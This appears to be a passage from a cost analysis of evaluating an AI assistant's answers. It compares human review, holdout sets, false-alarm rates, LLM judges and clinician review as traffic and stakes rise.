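
Human review delays releases. At six hours of reading a day, two people working in parallel need about four days for a 273-answer sample and nearly four weeks for the full audit, so the full audit should run in the background.

Waiting four days to release a new version is usually worthwhile. If the version improves 3% of answers, the assistant's customers miss about 200 better answers during the delay. If it is 10 points worse and stays live for a month, they lose 5,000. Comparing its sample with the previous version's would detect a fall that large about three times in four. On these figures, the wait is worthwhile if more than about one release in 20 is that bad. A trial on a small share of traffic, like Shopify's, can reduce the damage without delaying everyone.

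Holdouts have a different drawback, because developers can't learn from cases they can't see. Developers could have used the 1,200 holdout cases in the budget as prompt examples or extra development questions. Most of this loss is temporary, because developers receive each set after it has been used five times, which takes about four months.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If each of twelve monthly checks has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a drop in quality, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Responding to each false alarm with a full audit would take an average of 140 hours a year. Lowering the chance to 1% per check would reduce this to 28 hours, but the checks would miss more real drops.

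When people review every answer that a judge flags, they spend more of their time on false flags as the assistant improves. Suppose the judge rejects 70% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. When 23% of answers are bad, about a fifth of the flags are false. When only 2% are bad, more than three quarters of the flags are false, and reviewers find far fewer faults per hour.

### How traffic and stakes change the ranking

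The size of an audit depends on the precision the team wants, so it hardly changes with traffic. The cost of judging every live answer rises in direct proportion:

| Answers a month | Human review and holdouts, per year | One judge on every answer | Three judges on every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $41,400 | $360 | $1,080 |
| 50,000 | $41,400 | $18,000 | $54,000 |
| 5 million | $41,400 | $1.8 million | $5.4 million |

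At 1,000 answers a month, the full human programme costs about $3.45 per customer answer. A small team would do better with Husain and Shankar's minimum of one expert spending 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. At 5 million answers a month, human review is the cheapest safeguard in the table, and the team should run its judges on a sample. Random assignment costs the same as one judge at any scale, so it saves more money compared with a panel as traffic grows.

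How much the team can justify spending depends on what a bad answer costs the company. If each one costs $5, the audits and release samples must prevent about 5,900 bad answers a year, or 1% of the assistant's output, to recover the $29,300 spent on them. If each costs $500, preventing 59 is enough. None of the surveys reports how many bad answers a team's reviews prevented, so a company would have to estimate this from its own records.

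Labels also cost more when the stakes are higher. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that LLM ratings may replace human ones in low-stakes settings with well-defined criteria, but experts should remain the standard for safety and mental-health assessments. If a clinician costs $150 an hour and needs 15 minutes per answer, the same audits and release samples cost about $330,000 a year.

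A team whose clinical product gives only 1,000 answers a month could instead have one clinician read every answer before a patient sees it. This would cost $450,000 a year, about a third more than the audits, but it could stop individual mistakes rather than only estimate how common they are. In some of the teams Pan and colleagues studied, experts approve what the agent suggests. A team using this approach would still need a small blind sample, because clinicians who approve hundreds of answers a week may start to trust the assistant too readily.
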